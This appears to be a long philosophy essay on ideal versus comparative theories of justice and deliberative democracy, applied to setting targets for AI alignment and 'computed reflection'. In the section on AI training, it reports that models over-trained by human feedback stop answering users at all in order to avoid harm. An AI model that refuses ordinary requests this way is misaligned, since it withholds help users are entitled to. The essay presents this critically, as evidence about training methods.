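In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, Valentini (2010) accepts, as other defenders of Rawls do, that people can judge easy cases without a theory, but she gives harder examples. Is a country that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens more or less just than one where some citizens live in destitution? Is a country with the death penalty more or less just than one that has abolished it but has many more serious crimes? People's intuitions about these questions differ, and even one person's may conflict. Valentini thinks general principles are the way to put them in order.

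Valentini also argues that Rawls's principles already rank many societies. Rawls gives priority first to basic liberties, then to fair equality of opportunity, and then to the "difference principle", which allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. So a country that respects basic liberties, however unequal its incomes, is more just than one that violates them. Sen acknowledges that the difference principle can also be used to compare societies. Rawls does not say how to weigh one basic liberty against another, but Valentini sees this gap as a reason to develop the theory further rather than replace it.

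These replies defend general principles well, but they support ideals less well. "Basic liberties come before incomes" is a rule for ranking, much like the committee's agreement about safety and responsiveness. Valentini calls the overall picture that such principles gradually produce "perfect" justice, but a reader could accept the principles without ever completing that picture.

Another of her arguments does give people a reason to care about the top of the scale. Utilitarians think a society can always improve by increasing total welfare. On other views, there may be a point beyond which a society cannot become more just. If so, people need to know where it is to tell when to stop reforming their institutions and start preserving them.

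Before developers give a powerful AI a target that nobody can later change, they need to know whether the best available target is good enough. Comparisons alone cannot tell them, because one target may be better than another even if both are dreadful. Developers also need a minimum standard, but they can set one without describing an ideal, just as an examiner can set a pass mark without writing a perfect answer.

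Valentini also has doubts about the public discussion Sen relies on. He wants people to hear views from outside their own society, and some of those views deny that women are equal to men. Participants may never agree on anything if they have to accommodate such views, but if Sen excludes these views, he is relying on a commitment to equality that people must make before the discussion starts. She suspects that he does rely on such a commitment, which would bring him closer to Rawls than he claims.

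In Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), Ingrid Robeyns rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant. But she agrees that theorists should shift their attention toward changes that would make societies more just, because she thinks his criticism of current political philosophy is correct. She thinks this change of priorities is what really matters.

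### Comparison in the training of AI systems

AI developers may already be following Sen's approach. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025), a self-published essay, argues that the usual way of training language models is nonideal theory in practice. Early AI programmers wrote explicit rules, such as one that treats an email as spam if it contains "lottery winner", "click here" and "urgent". A programmer building an ethical machine this way would first have had to decide what is ethical, which Pattison compares to ideal theory.

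Developers train language models by comparing answers, without having to say what a perfect answer would be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater chooses the better or less harmful one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. They then train the first model to write answers that score highly. Pattison adds that developers fix faults as they appear, write policies mostly as lists of things to avoid, and expect to keep revising them.

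Some developers also use written principles. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model criticizes and rewrites its answers using principles from a list. Pattison still counts this as nonideal, because Anthropic's researchers chose the original principles ad hoc and developed many of them by trial and error.

Pattison doubts that the models learn an ideal from raters, even if the raters have one in mind when they choose. Models that go through too many rounds of this training stop answering users at all. Saying nothing reliably avoids harm, so Pattison infers that the models have learned what to avoid rather than what to aim for. Models also answer moral questions inconsistently across languages, which would be surprising if they had learned a single consistent ideal. Pattison suggests replacing the image of a mountain with that of a pit, which people can climb out of in many directions.

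This is a reasonable description of much AI training up to early 2025, but it does not show that people can choose an alignment target without an ideal. Raters compare outputs, and someone who chooses between two answers about a tax return is not deciding whether the AI should follow instructions, current preferences or idealized values. Developers could even use such comparisons to pursue idealized values, by asking raters which answer they would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts and had a month to think.

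The raters' standards may come from the developer's instructions or from their own opinions, and neither has necessarily been through the public discussion that Sen wants. If most raters share a prejudice, the reward model may learn it, and later models will then appear to improve as they conform to it more closely. Pattison cites developers' steady progress against toxic output as evidence that comparison works. But most people already agree that toxic output is bad, so this progress is mainly on what Valentini would call the easy cases. The inconsistency between languages is also a problem for Pattison's argument, because it resembles the conflicts between judgements that Valentini says people need general principles to resolve.

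The models that stopped answering are better evidence for Sen's view. Developers could tell that something had gone wrong without a description of a perfect model, but only because they wanted models to be helpful as well as harmless.

Pattison accepts that ideals may become more useful when AI systems have to make long-range plans, promote people's well-being instead of only avoiding harm, or deal with deep moral conflicts. Computed reflection would involve all three, so the success of current training is weak evidence that the designers of computed reflection can do without an ideal.

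### Sen's objections and the ideal adviser

Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed adviser in Railton's example, ranks the options that Lonnie actually has. Sen's argument about distance does not apply to Lonnie-Plus, who does not need to measure how far each drink is from a perfect one. Sen's other argument still applies to easy cases, since the committee can reject W without an adviser or a perfect target.

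The redundancy objection is less damaging to an adviser than to a perfect society. Designers of computed reflection give the imagined person more facts and more time because they believe that such people judge better. They can believe this without knowing what the person would conclude, so they can't replace the adviser by applying the standard themselves. Similarly, a patient may know that a doctor who has seen the test results will judge better than one who has not, without knowing what the doctor will say. The committee learned nothing from the perfect target that was not already in its scores, but an adviser might point out that Z is less safe than the members thought, or that they have given too little weight to correction.

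The flute case is more troubling for computed reflection. All three theorists already know who made the flute, who can play it and who has no toys, so more information of this kind would not help. If Sen is right that some conflicts remain even when people know everything, well-informed advisers may also produce only a partial ordering. Yudkowsky's CEV allows for this, since the AI is meant to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In this respect, CEV resembles Sen's partial agreements more than Rawls's single set of principles. But if the advisers agree only on cases like W, people could have settled those cases without the AI.

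An adviser is therefore useful only for comparisons that people cannot make now but would agree on if they knew more and had longer to think. Nobody knows how many such comparisons there are. To find out, researchers could give groups several pairs of targets as difficult to compare as X and Z, let them rank what they can, and then provide the facts and time they lacked. If most groups then ranked many of the remaining pairs the same way, this would support the case for an adviser. If the groups remained divided, as the three theorists are about the flute, it would support Sen.

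A similar test could compare groups that first describe a perfect target with groups that spend the same time discussing their criteria. If Barrett is right, the first groups should have no special advantage. The philosophical claim that ideals are redundant would need different evidence. A single convincing principle of justice with a real sweet spot would refute it, as would a ranking that people could justify only by referring to an ideal.

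## Why deliberative democrats doubt Habermas's ideal speech situation

Sen leaves much of the ranking of options to public discussion, which often goes badly. Rich people can buy attention, and workers may agree with an employer for fear of losing their jobs. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) described a discussion without these faults, the *ideal speech situation*, which is open to all, free of coercion and decided only by the better argument. The phrase comes from his theory of truth, and his account of how people should argue about norms is slightly different, but Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) uses the phrase for both because it has caught on.

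Deliberative democrats drew heavily on Habermas, but many of them doubt that actual politics should look anything like his ideal speech situation. Habermas also doubted this in his later work.

### The rules and the test

Habermas adapted the rules of the ideal speech situation from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, anyone who can speak and act may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion, inside the discussion or outside it, to keep others from exercising these rights. *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr 1990) includes essays by both men.

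Habermas argues that people already presuppose these rules whenever they argue in earnest. Someone who lies to a friend may get her to believe something, but convincing her would have meant giving her reasons she could judge for herself. Similarly, a committee that silences the members who object to a policy cannot coherently claim to have convinced itself that the policy is justified. Anyone who argues against the rules commits what Habermas calls a performative contradiction, because he relies on them when he expects his listeners to weigh what he says freely.

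Habermas acknowledges that the argument covers only what people commit themselves to while they argue. A dictator who gives orders without offering reasons does not contradict himself. Habermas therefore adds an assumption about what it means to justify a norm. In the resulting test, a norm is valid if everyone affected could accept it as a participant in such a discussion, knowing how it would probably affect each person's interests if people generally followed it.

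Suppose a village facing a drought considers giving every household the same amount of water. One household needs more because a member is on dialysis. If that household could not accept the rule after everyone had heard its reasons, the rule is not valid, though a version with a medical exemption might be. A household that just wants to fill its swimming pool cannot block the rule in this way, because it has to persuade the others. If a household agrees because a neighbour has paid it, its agreement does not count.

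Habermas (1998) holds that moral commands have lost their religious and metaphysical foundation, and that discourse ethics cannot treat valid norms as facts that exist independently of discussion. The village therefore has no separate list of valid norms to check its conclusion against. Estlund also values ideal deliberation as a way of reaching correct answers, but he leaves open whether people discover those answers or make them.

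### Habermas against the blueprint

Some readers took the rules as a plan for institutions. The philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote in 1989 that institutions should mirror the ideal procedure "so far as possible", as Estlund (2006) notes in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*.

In *Between Facts and Norms* (German 1992, English 1996), Habermas argued against Cohen that the deliberative procedure belongs at the core of the constitutional political system and is not a model for all social institutions, or even for all government ones. He described a society that settles everything by discussion as a methodological fiction, useful for showing by contrast how much any complex society depends on other things, such as division of labour and decisions made under time pressure.

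His alternative has two levels. Parliaments and courts deliberate under formal rules and make binding decisions. Citizens raise problems and arguments in an informal public sphere of newspapers, associations and protests, which Habermas calls "wild" and "anarchic". He prefers to leave this sphere unrestricted even though that exposes it to inequality and bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he outlined the two levels in his early work on the public sphere, where he asked for an account of public opinion that actual institutions could realize. Later writers developed this division of labour into the idea of a deliberative system.

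Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, also denied that it was utopian in the dangerous sense. In his essay for Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he argues that its basic principles do not require a forecast of history or a detailed picture of a better world.

### Whose ways of speaking count

Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders raised an objection in the 1990s that still applies when the ideal speech situation is used only to judge actual discussions, not as a blueprint for them. People who judge discussions by the ideal may listen for calm argument and discount everything else. According to Scudder's (2015) summary, both writers argue that admitting only rational argument favours those already in power, including white men, over groups that rely more on rhetoric or emotional speech.

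Sanders supports this with studies of American juries. Jurors have equal rights to speak and one vote each, yet men of high social status tend to talk more and are more likely to become foremen. She concludes that deliberation needs a commitment to equality that it cannot produce by itself. Without this commitment, more discussion in an unequal society may make the inequality worse. She suggests giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own situation without having to present it as a step toward agreement.

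Young calls the problem internal exclusion, meaning that people are allowed to take part but the others do not take them seriously. She wants deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument. *Storytelling*, a page of course notes on her work from Internet: Knowledge and Community, explains that stories can convey what life is like in a particular social position and where people's values come from. In the village, the dialysis patient could say that some households have medical needs, but neighbours who have never seen the treatment may understand the claim only after she describes a week of it. Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource* criticizes the demand that citizens set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common. She worries that the views of privileged groups easily pass for the common good.

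Habermas can reply that his rules already protect these speakers, since they let everyone express needs and attitudes in any style. If jurors ignore a woman because of her accent, the better argument is not deciding the matter, so Young and Sanders are criticizing actual discussions by his standard. This reply works well for the test of validity, but it is less helpful to someone running a meeting, who can give everyone an equal turn and still not get the others to listen. Young also presents storytelling as a supplement to argument, so she and Habermas can agree that people may question the claims a story supports. Wu's (2022) paper on plural modes of communication, *論審議的多元溝通模式*, takes a similar position and would admit rhetoric and stories at several stages of deliberation if they meet minimum standards.

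### Self-interest and power

In 2010, Jane Mansbridge and eight co-authors, including Estlund, objected to another common reading of the ideal, according to which citizens should speak only about the common good. A group can hardly find out what is good for all its members if they hide their own interests. A farmer who says the water rule would ruin him gives the village information it needs.

Mansbridge and her co-authors also allow some kinds of negotiation in deliberation. In an example from the management theorist Mary Parker Follett, one reader in a library wants the window open and another wants it shut. They open a window in the next room, which gives the first reader air and keeps the second out of the draught, so neither gives up an interest or threatens the other. Mansbridge and her co-authors still exclude threats from deliberation. They accept voting and tougher bargaining, which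 involve coercive power, as separate methods, provided that citizens could justify using them in a discussion that meets the deliberative standard.

Habermas had already conceded much of this. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he accepts compromise where interests conflict and nobody can show that a particular solution is in everyone's interest, provided that the bargaining conditions are fair and people justify those conditions by argument. He keeps bargaining further from discourse proper than Mansbridge and her co-authors do. Both sides still judge whether bargaining is fair by what people could accept without threats.

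### When one departure offsets another

Estlund's objection is about what citizens should do when others break the rules. He begins with the New England town meeting, where speakers must wait their turn and keep to the subject. These rules improve the discussion, so it may seem that all public communication should follow similar rules.

Estlund thinks it would be a mistake to hold people to the rules of ideal deliberation. Kurt, for example, owns a small press and publishes poems by himself and his friends, although most poets have no such access to print. Emma, who thinks that all states are illegitimate, writes about other ways of organizing society and won't discuss what would be best for her country. Francis makes films that change the views of millions of people without offering an argument. Each breaks one of the rules, and a society that held them to it would lose valuable work.

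In ordinary politics, such as campaigns and demonstrations, Estlund thinks it would be good if everyone followed the rules, but he is sure that they will not, and this changes what each person ought to do. Americans have a duty to drive on the right only as long as most other drivers do, and a duty not to interrupt may lapse when everyone else is interrupting. If a rich group drowns out its opponents and they keep politely waiting their turn, they let money decide the outcome. A noisy protest takes the discussion further from the ideal but may bring its conclusion closer to the one an ideal discussion would have reached. This is a version of the problem of the second best.

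He thinks the protesters may use enough pressure to offset the original distortion, but may not silence the other side completely. Offsetting power doesn't restore the ideal, however. If you hold a gun to my head and I hold one to yours, your threat may influence the discussion less than if I were unarmed, but we are certainly not in an ideal speech situation.

Estlund also describes a case in which some inequality might improve political discussion. In a city of 200,000 voters, each person may contribute $5 to campaigns, for a total of $1 million. The city then sells vouchers worth $50 each to a campaign. A voter's first voucher costs $50, and each further one costs about 75% more than the last, up to $469 for the fifth. Suppose 5% of voters buy at least one, 4% buy at least two, and so on down to 1% who buy all five. The revenue above the vouchers' face value pays for a free voucher worth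 about $14 for everyone else. The largest contributors now put in $255 each, the other 95% of voters put in $19 each, and the total rises to about $5.1 million. Nobody puts in less than under strict equality. Estlund admits he cannot say whether the extra political activity would outweigh the harm from the inequality.

He accepts mirroring only in the formal conduct of bodies such as legislatures. Even if the farm lobby has bought support for subsidies, opponents in the chamber may not play recordings of cash registers and mooing cattle whenever a supporter speaks. But protesters can do so outside, so keeping strict rules inside does less harm.

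Habermas needs little defence here, because Estlund says that Habermas does not favour mirroring. Estlund also uses the ideal to identify distortions and to define the result that the countermeasures should aim for. They disagree more over whether political decisions can be better or worse by a standard independent of the procedure. Estlund accuses Habermas of "political nihilism" on this point, and Trejo-Mathys, in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, replies that the charge rests on a misunderstanding.

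Estlund's approach is hard to apply because somebody has to judge which view has suffered from an imbalance of power, and most groups think theirs has. Sometimes the money or the threats are visible. When they aren't, those judging would need some idea of what people would have concluded in a fair discussion, and an AI might offer to tell them.

### Predicting the agreement

Estlund wants actual politics to reach roughly the conclusions of an ideal deliberation without resembling one. A computer simulation would resemble a parliament even less, but that is no objection if only the conclusions matter.

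Defenders of computed reflection can also argue that a hypothetical agreement matters because it may draw attention to reasons that hold independently of it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin allowed this, though he remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all and so cannot bind people as a promise does. If the dialysis patient would have persuaded her neighbours, this is because she has a good reason for needing more water, whether or not the village ever meets. An AI that worked out how the discussion would go could find and report that reason.

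One reply is that nobody can predict what people would agree to. According to Estlund, Habermas insists that philosophers cannot credibly claim to know the result of an ideal discussion unless people hold an actual one. Habermas treats each person as the final judge of their own interests, but others may question how they describe them, so people's understanding of their interests can change as they talk. Outsiders also make mistakes about what others want. In a 1997 essay, Young discusses a survey for a public health plan in Oregon, in which many able-bodied people said they would rather be dead than use a wheelchair. Wheelchair users generally do not feel this way about their lives. Young thinks the respondents projected their own fears onto other people. An AI would probably have much better information than the respondents did, but it could make the same kind of mistake about people who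 left few records.

Apel adds that nobody can predict how people will react to a prediction about themselves once they hear it. Marx predicted that workers would become poorer, and workers responded in part by forming trade unions. Apel's claim is too strong if it means that such prediction is impossible in principle. Suppose 70% of a town would support a rule if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of *p*% changes support to (90 − *p*/2)%. A published forecast of 70% would be wrong, because support would fall to 55%, but a published forecast of 60% would be right. In 1954, the social scientist Herbert Simon proved that a correct published forecast exists whenever people's reactions change without sudden jumps. To find it, the forecaster still has to know how people would react. Publishing the forecast would also lower support from 70% to 60%, so the town could not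 treat the figure as a report of what it would have decided anyway.

Predictions about an ideal discussion are harder to check. Someone who forecasts actual town meetings can build up a record of successes and failures, but the ideal discussion never takes place. If Habermas is right about moral facts, there is also no independent list of correct answers to check the predictions against. Researchers could still test whether an AI predicts what actual groups decide when they have more time and information. Success would be some evidence that it can predict the ideal discussion, though the strength of that evidence would depend on how far those groups still were from the ideal.

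### Whether a correct prediction has authority

The other reply grants that the prediction is correct. Suppose an AI makes a sealed forecast of each town meeting's decision and has been right a hundred times. The mayor cancels the next meeting and enforces the AI's forecast instead. The residents have little reason to doubt the forecast, but they can still ask what gave the mayor the right to impose it.

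Estlund distinguishes two things the mayor might lack. *Authority* is the moral power to create a duty to obey by giving a command. A command has *legitimacy* if the process that produced it makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce it. Neither follows from being right. Estlund calls the belief that being right is enough the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, even if the pope knew God's will, that would not entitle Catholics to force atheists to live by it, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope knows. Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Many mistaken views are qualified, but some are not, such as the belief that one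 race should rule another.

Estlund does not require everyone to take part in every decision. He denies that democracy is valuable only because it is fair, since a coin flip is also fair and nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. He also sees nothing particularly offensive in having all citizens discuss an issue and a small random group then vote on it, if this had practical advantages. His objection to the envelope therefore seems to depend on whether residents could reasonably doubt the AI. If everyone with a qualified point of view accepted its reliability and right to rule, he would have much less to object to.

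Other deliberative democrats object even then. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, by Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, treats citizens as agents who take part in governing themselves, directly or through representatives. Officials owe them reasons both to justify a decision and to show respect. A computed agreement might supply the justification, but it shows little respect to people who never had a chance to answer. Cristina Lafont points out that the deliberative and democratic parts of the ideal can conflict, because a procedure can have one quality without the other. The envelope is an extreme case, since it might contain the best-argued decision the town could reach even though nobody in the town made it.

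Habermas himself treats validity and legitimacy differently. He considers a moral norm valid if people *could* accept it, so a correct prediction could in principle identify a valid norm. For a law to be legitimate, *Between Facts and Norms* also requires a legislative process that citizens have established by law and can take part in. The mayor has not used such a process, so his norm lacks legitimacy as law, however good it is.

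The mayor could instead read out the AI's prediction and its reasons at the meeting and let the residents decide. This respects their authority and lets them use what the AI has found. Some forms of AI-mediated discussion may do the same. But suppose the AI predicts what the residents would conclude in an ideal discussion, and they hear its reasons and vote the other way. Either the prediction was wrong or their discussion fell short of the ideal, and they cannot tell which from the vote alone.

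## Deliberation as the work of a whole political system

In a national democracy, voters hear arguments from newspapers, campaigns, colleagues and relatives, while parliaments and courts make most of the decisions. In *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman, Chambers and colleagues (2012) argue that no single forum, however good, can deliberate enough to make most of a democracy's decisions legitimate. They propose judging the whole *deliberative system*, meaning the linked institutions and publics that share the work of deliberation. Deliberative democrats call this change of focus the "systemic turn".

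### Three functions

Mansbridge and her co-authors give such a system three functions. The *epistemic* function is to produce opinions and decisions that take account of the facts and all relevant considerations. The *ethical* function is to encourage citizens to respect each other as people with reasons of their own. The *democratic* function is to include people on equal terms and to exclude nobody without a justification that those excluded could reasonably accept. Dean and colleagues (2019) point out that Mark Warren, one of the co-authors, later named three different functions, including collective decision-making.

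One part of a system can perform some function badly and still help the whole. Heckling in the British House of Commons is disrespectful, but it encourages members to look for flaws in the reasoning of a government that can otherwise rely on its majority. Activists who meet only like-minded people can develop ideas that a mixed group might have dismissed too early. Negotiators on sensitive matters may need to meet in secret.

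Dryzek (2017), in *The Forum, The System, and the Polity*, compares this division of labour to a trial. Nobody expects the lawyers to change their minds, and they leave the jurors alone to weigh what both sides said. He thinks legislators, like the lawyers, justify their positions well but rarely reconsider them, while ordinary citizens in small forums are better at reconsidering. He would link a "chamber of justification" to a "chamber of reflection", perhaps by replacing an upper house with randomly chosen citizens who deliberate but do not legislate.

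An admirable forum can also do harm. British health authorities set up citizens' juries, which are small groups of citizens chosen more or less at random. John Parkinson found that the juries gave wider public discussion a focus, but also partly displaced the advocacy groups that had been arguing about health care for years.

### A protest at a hospital

In 1955, Cook County Hospital in Chicago had to decide whether to expand its main building or open a second branch. Experts considered factors ranging from parking to the cost of dividing up advanced equipment, and the hospital chose the branch. Spokespeople for the city's African American community raised an objection that, according to Mansbridge and colleagues, the experts had never considered. The public hospital was racially integrated, and a new branch in the chosen area would have undermined a proposed campaign to make private hospitals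 there integrate too.

Suppose the hospital's board had refused to hear the objectors, and they had come to its next meeting and chanted until it adjourned. This would have been poor deliberation. Chanting leaves out the details of an argument and gives the board no chance to answer, and the board would have adjourned because of pressure, not persuasion. But the board would have learned of a serious consequence that its experts had missed, and a group with a great deal at stake would have gained some influence. The protest would have served the epistemic and democratic functions, though it would probably have reduced respect. Mansbridge and her co-authors accept that greater inclusion may sometimes require less civility.

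The verdict on the chanting depends on what else was happening. If the newspapers had already reported the objection and the board had answered it in detail, the same chanting would have told nobody anything new. Mansbridge and her co-authors acknowledge the danger that a theorist could find some benefit in any disruption. They would weigh the inequalities that a protest corrects against its tendency to discourage discussion, in the short and long run, but they do not say how much weight each should get. Dryzek objects that they give no effective way to assess the system as a whole. He would instead look beyond the system to the norms that hold a society together, and ask how deliberative those norms are and how people formed them.

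Sen's partial orderings could help compare two systems when one does better on all three functions. But the hospital protest makes the system better at two and worse at one, so people who agree about all its effects could still disagree about whether it improves the system overall.

### Five ways to fail

A system can correct its mistakes only if its parts are partly independent of each other. Mansbridge and her co-authors call the loss of this independence *tight coupling*. Their example is the American government's internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when the better argument could not gain acceptance in any institution.

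*Decoupling* occurs when good reasons from one part do not reach the others, as when some American legislators resist scientists' data on global warming. *Institutional domination* occurs when one part controls the rest, as in a dictatorship or, to a lesser degree, in Italy when Silvio Berlusconi was prime minister and his company controlled major media outlets. *Social domination* occurs when a class or interest has too much influence in many parts at once. Rich people, for example, can pay for campaigns, newspapers and university research. The last failure is *entrenched partisanship*, in which people listen only to their own side. Civil disobedience against segregation, for example, would have achieved little if everyone had already made up their minds.

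Fixing one of these failures can cause another. A government could deal with decoupling by making every agency, court and school rely on the same expert panel. This would spread good reasons quickly, along with the panel's mistakes.

### A system in which citizens do not deliberate

Owen and Smith, in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn* (2015), object that a system could pass this kind of test even if no citizens deliberated with each other. They think the basic idea of deliberative democracy is that free and equal citizens justify their laws and institutions to one another. A theory that does not require this is, in their view, no longer guided by that ideal.

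Owen and Smith's clearest example is Robert Goodin's "distributed deliberation", in which a party caucus, a parliamentary debate, an election campaign and bargaining after the election each supply a different deliberative virtue. Politicians do all the talking, and citizens only vote. Goodin assumes that this sequence can serve the same purpose as a discussion among citizens. Owen and Smith doubt it, because people who reason together may find reasons none of them had before. Citizens may also be more willing to uphold their institutions if they can see themselves as equals reasoning together.

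Owen and Smith also worry about the people harmed by bad behaviour that improves deliberation overall. Dryzek had argued that the populist politician Pauline Hanson, who was not averse to racial stereotyping, made Australia more deliberative in one respect, because views that people had taken for granted or ignored became clearer in response to her. Owen and Smith object that this treats the people she attacked as means to better deliberation by everyone else. Rawls similarly objected that utilitarianism lets gains to some people make up for losses to others. Respect could increase in a society overall while one vulnerable group received less of it.

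Mansbridge and her co-authors have a partial reply. They ask theorists to judge the parts of the system as well as the whole, and they treat mutual respect as intrinsic to deliberation. Owen and Smith acknowledge this, but cannot see what mutual respect would mean in a system that has room for very aggressive partisans.

Dennis Thompson, another of the 2012 co-authors, offers a different defence. He argues that not every practice has to be deliberative, but people should at some point justify each one through deliberation. A parliament might, for example, debate whether its committees should meet in secret. Dryzek accepts this idea, which he calls "meta-deliberation", but admits that wide debates about the whole system are rare and usually come with constitutional crises. Even in such a debate, a majority could approve a practice that harms a minority.

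Archon Fung's rule is more useful here. It allows people to depart further from deliberative norms the more unequal their circumstances are and the less others are willing to reciprocate. This would probably excuse the hospital protesters, but it does not permit a politician to attack people weaker than she is. Owen and Smith find the rule convincing and suggest that outside such circumstances every part of the system might have to meet a "deliberative minimum".

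Owen and Smith also propose starting from the *deliberative stance*, in which people treat each other as equals and exchange reasons as if they had to reach a practical judgement together. A good system enables citizens to do this and spreads the ability fairly among them. Thompson pointed out that citizens might then deliberate everywhere and still have no influence on decisions. Owen and Smith agree that their account has to connect citizens' discussions to decision-making power. A deliberative system therefore seems to need both citizens who reason with each other and institutions that respond to them.

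### A long reflection with many parts

A deliberative system is a less idealized model for a long reflection than the enormous seminar of patient, fair-minded people that someone planning one might picture. It allows for biased experts, inattentive citizens and politicians who never admit a mistake, and it relies on other people to notice their errors.

Owen and Smith list seven components that Dryzek has identified in such a system. The examples in the last column are invented.

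| Component | What it covers | Example from a long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Private sphere | Everyday talk | Parents and children argue about whether people should live for centuries |
| Public space | Open discussion among citizens, in the media and in associations | Expert bodies, newspapers, churches and opposition movements publish rival views |
| Empowered space | The places where people make collective decisions | Legislatures and courts decide which irreversible projects must wait |
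| Transmission | The routes from public space to empowered space | A citizens' assembly sends a legislature the best arguments on each side |
| Accountability | The duty of decision-makers to answer to the public | A court explains why it let a project go ahead, and opponents can appeal |
| Meta-deliberation | Discussion of how well the system itself deliberates | A public inquiry every 20 years asks whose views are missing |
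| Decisiveness | The system's influence compared with other political forces | Companies and armies obey when a legislature postpones a project |

Involve's *Room for a View* adapts these components to the United Kingdom. It assesses the health of public space by the range of views that people can see and that influence one another. This would also be a sensible way to assess a long reflection.

No world government connects the parts of a global deliberative system. In *Global Democratization* (2011), Dryzek assumes that worldwide elections are not feasible and considers alternatives such as a global citizens' assembly chosen more or less at random. He thinks this might be cheaper than an elected assembly, and easier for China's government to accept because it would not require national elections. He also distinguishes a system from a "soup", in which democratic practices multiply but have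 no stable connection to each other or to centres of power. A soup might be enough for people to exchange ideas about value, but it would not stop a country or company from settling the question for everyone while others were still discussing it.

An AI that computes idealized values delivers one result at one time, even if the result includes probabilities or leaves some matters open. A political system produces many decisions, often provisional, and some of them have no specific date. Mansbridge and her co-authors give the example of the widespread conclusion that employers should not discriminate by race or sex, which came partly from laws but also from countless choices by people and institutions that had heard the arguments.

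People in a long reflection could keep correcting earlier conclusions, but they might never know when they had finished. They would have to set a rule for when to allow an irreversible project, and they might set it badly. A computation has a clearer end, but only because its designers have already decided when it should stop.

### What a computation could supply

Designers could make a computation one component of the system instead of a replacement for it. In *What is a deliberative system?*, Bevir and Chan (2021) contrast functional accounts of deliberative systems with an interpretive account, which treats these systems as products of the participants' beliefs and actions. On a functional account, an AI that brought relevant considerations into a debate would be part of the system, much as a committee is. On an interpretive account, its role would depend on how people understood it, so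 people in one town might treat a forecast as evidence while people in another treated the same forecast as an order.

The epistemic function is the easiest for an AI to serve. If Chicago's campaigners had written about their plans in local newspapers, an AI that searched those papers might have warned the hospital's experts. An AI could also explain expert reasoning to citizens and citizens' worries to experts, work that Thomas Christiano, another of the 2012 co-authors, assigns to "translators". But it should not simply take over the choice of means while citizens choose the ends. Where to put a hospital branch looked like a question of means until people saw how it would affect the campaign against segregation.

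Respect is harder to automate because, as Mansbridge and colleagues say, respecting people in deliberation includes being open to what they say. An AI could help two opponents state their complaints less insultingly, but they wouldn't show each other this respect by letting the AI settle the matter.

An AI could include more people than any parliament if it drew on the recorded views of everyone alive. But Stone argues that people want more from democracy than inclusion, because critics of small citizens' forums also implicitly appeal to popular sovereignty. An AI might give every person's views equal weight and still leave the people with no power over the decision.

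Institutions that all use the same AI also risk missing the same mistakes. Suppose an expert body, a citizens' assembly and a court each miss a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time. If they miss it independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose they all consult one AI, whose errors cause all three to miss the mistake 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each independently misses it one time in nine, so each body's overall failure rate is still 20%. But all three now miss the mistake about 10.1% of the time. Testing each institution separately would not reveal that the system had become tightly coupled.

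Owen and Smith's objection is stronger against an AI that delivers conclusions than against Goodin's politicians, who at least argue with each other and face voters. A simulation of citizens might produce new reasons, as a real discussion does, but actual citizens would not share those reasons until somebody explained them. Owen and Smith also say that people need practice to be able to deliberate. If an AI usually gives better answers than they do, people have less reason to practise, and after a generation few of them may be able to tell when it is wrong.

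The objection is much weaker against an AI that only supplies arguments. Dryzek recommends that small citizens' forums pass their arguments to the wider public, not just their conclusions, and developers could design an AI to do the same. Citizens would still have to judge the arguments. The objection is also weak where an AI speaks for people who cannot take part, such as future generations, unless it displaces human advocates who would have represented them better.

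### Evidence that a system reflects well

People who change their minds after a discussion may have learned something or given in to pressure. Simon Niemeyer's index of "intersubjective consistency", which Dryzek cites, is a better test of deliberation than a change of mind. It measures how far people who agree about values and beliefs also agree about what to do. Suppose two residents both care most about patients' travel time and believe that the buses are slow, but only one wants a second hospital branch. At least one of them has probably overlooked something. If such residents agree about the branch more often after a discussion, the index rises. Niemeyer frequently finds that the relationship between the two kinds of agreement is weak before deliberation and stronger afterwards.

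This is evidence that people have connected their preferences to their reasons, but not that the reasons are good. A town whose residents had all thought through the same prejudice could score very well. An AI could also raise the score by telling people which policy fits their values, and they might believe it without thinking. Researchers could check for this by taking the AI away and asking residents to explain their choice to someone who disagrees.

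A test of the whole system would have to follow arguments from one institution to another. Researchers could take complaints that later turned out to be correct, measure how long each took to reach people with the power to act, and check whether complaints from poor neighbourhoods took longer. They could also study how officials respond when a scientific finding behind a policy turns out to be false. If officials keep the policy and find a new justification, the finding was probably not why they supported it.

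## Leaving facts out versus assuming false ones

A deliberative system has to work with people as they are, including the biased and the inattentive, but anyone who specifies a computed reflection has to simplify them first. Assuming something false about people can be riskier than leaving facts out. A bus company planning a timetable can ignore its passengers' names without harming anyone. If it also assumes that every passenger can climb the steps, it may conclude that twenty seconds at each stop is enough. That will be too short whenever someone in a wheelchair is waiting, and the driver may then blame her for the delay.

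In 1987, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished two kinds of simplification, *abstraction* and *idealization*. Abstraction leaves out some features of a case, so the reasoning holds whether or not the case has them. Idealization assumes something false about the case, usually something flattering, so the reasoning applies only to cases where the assumption is true.

### Enhanced people

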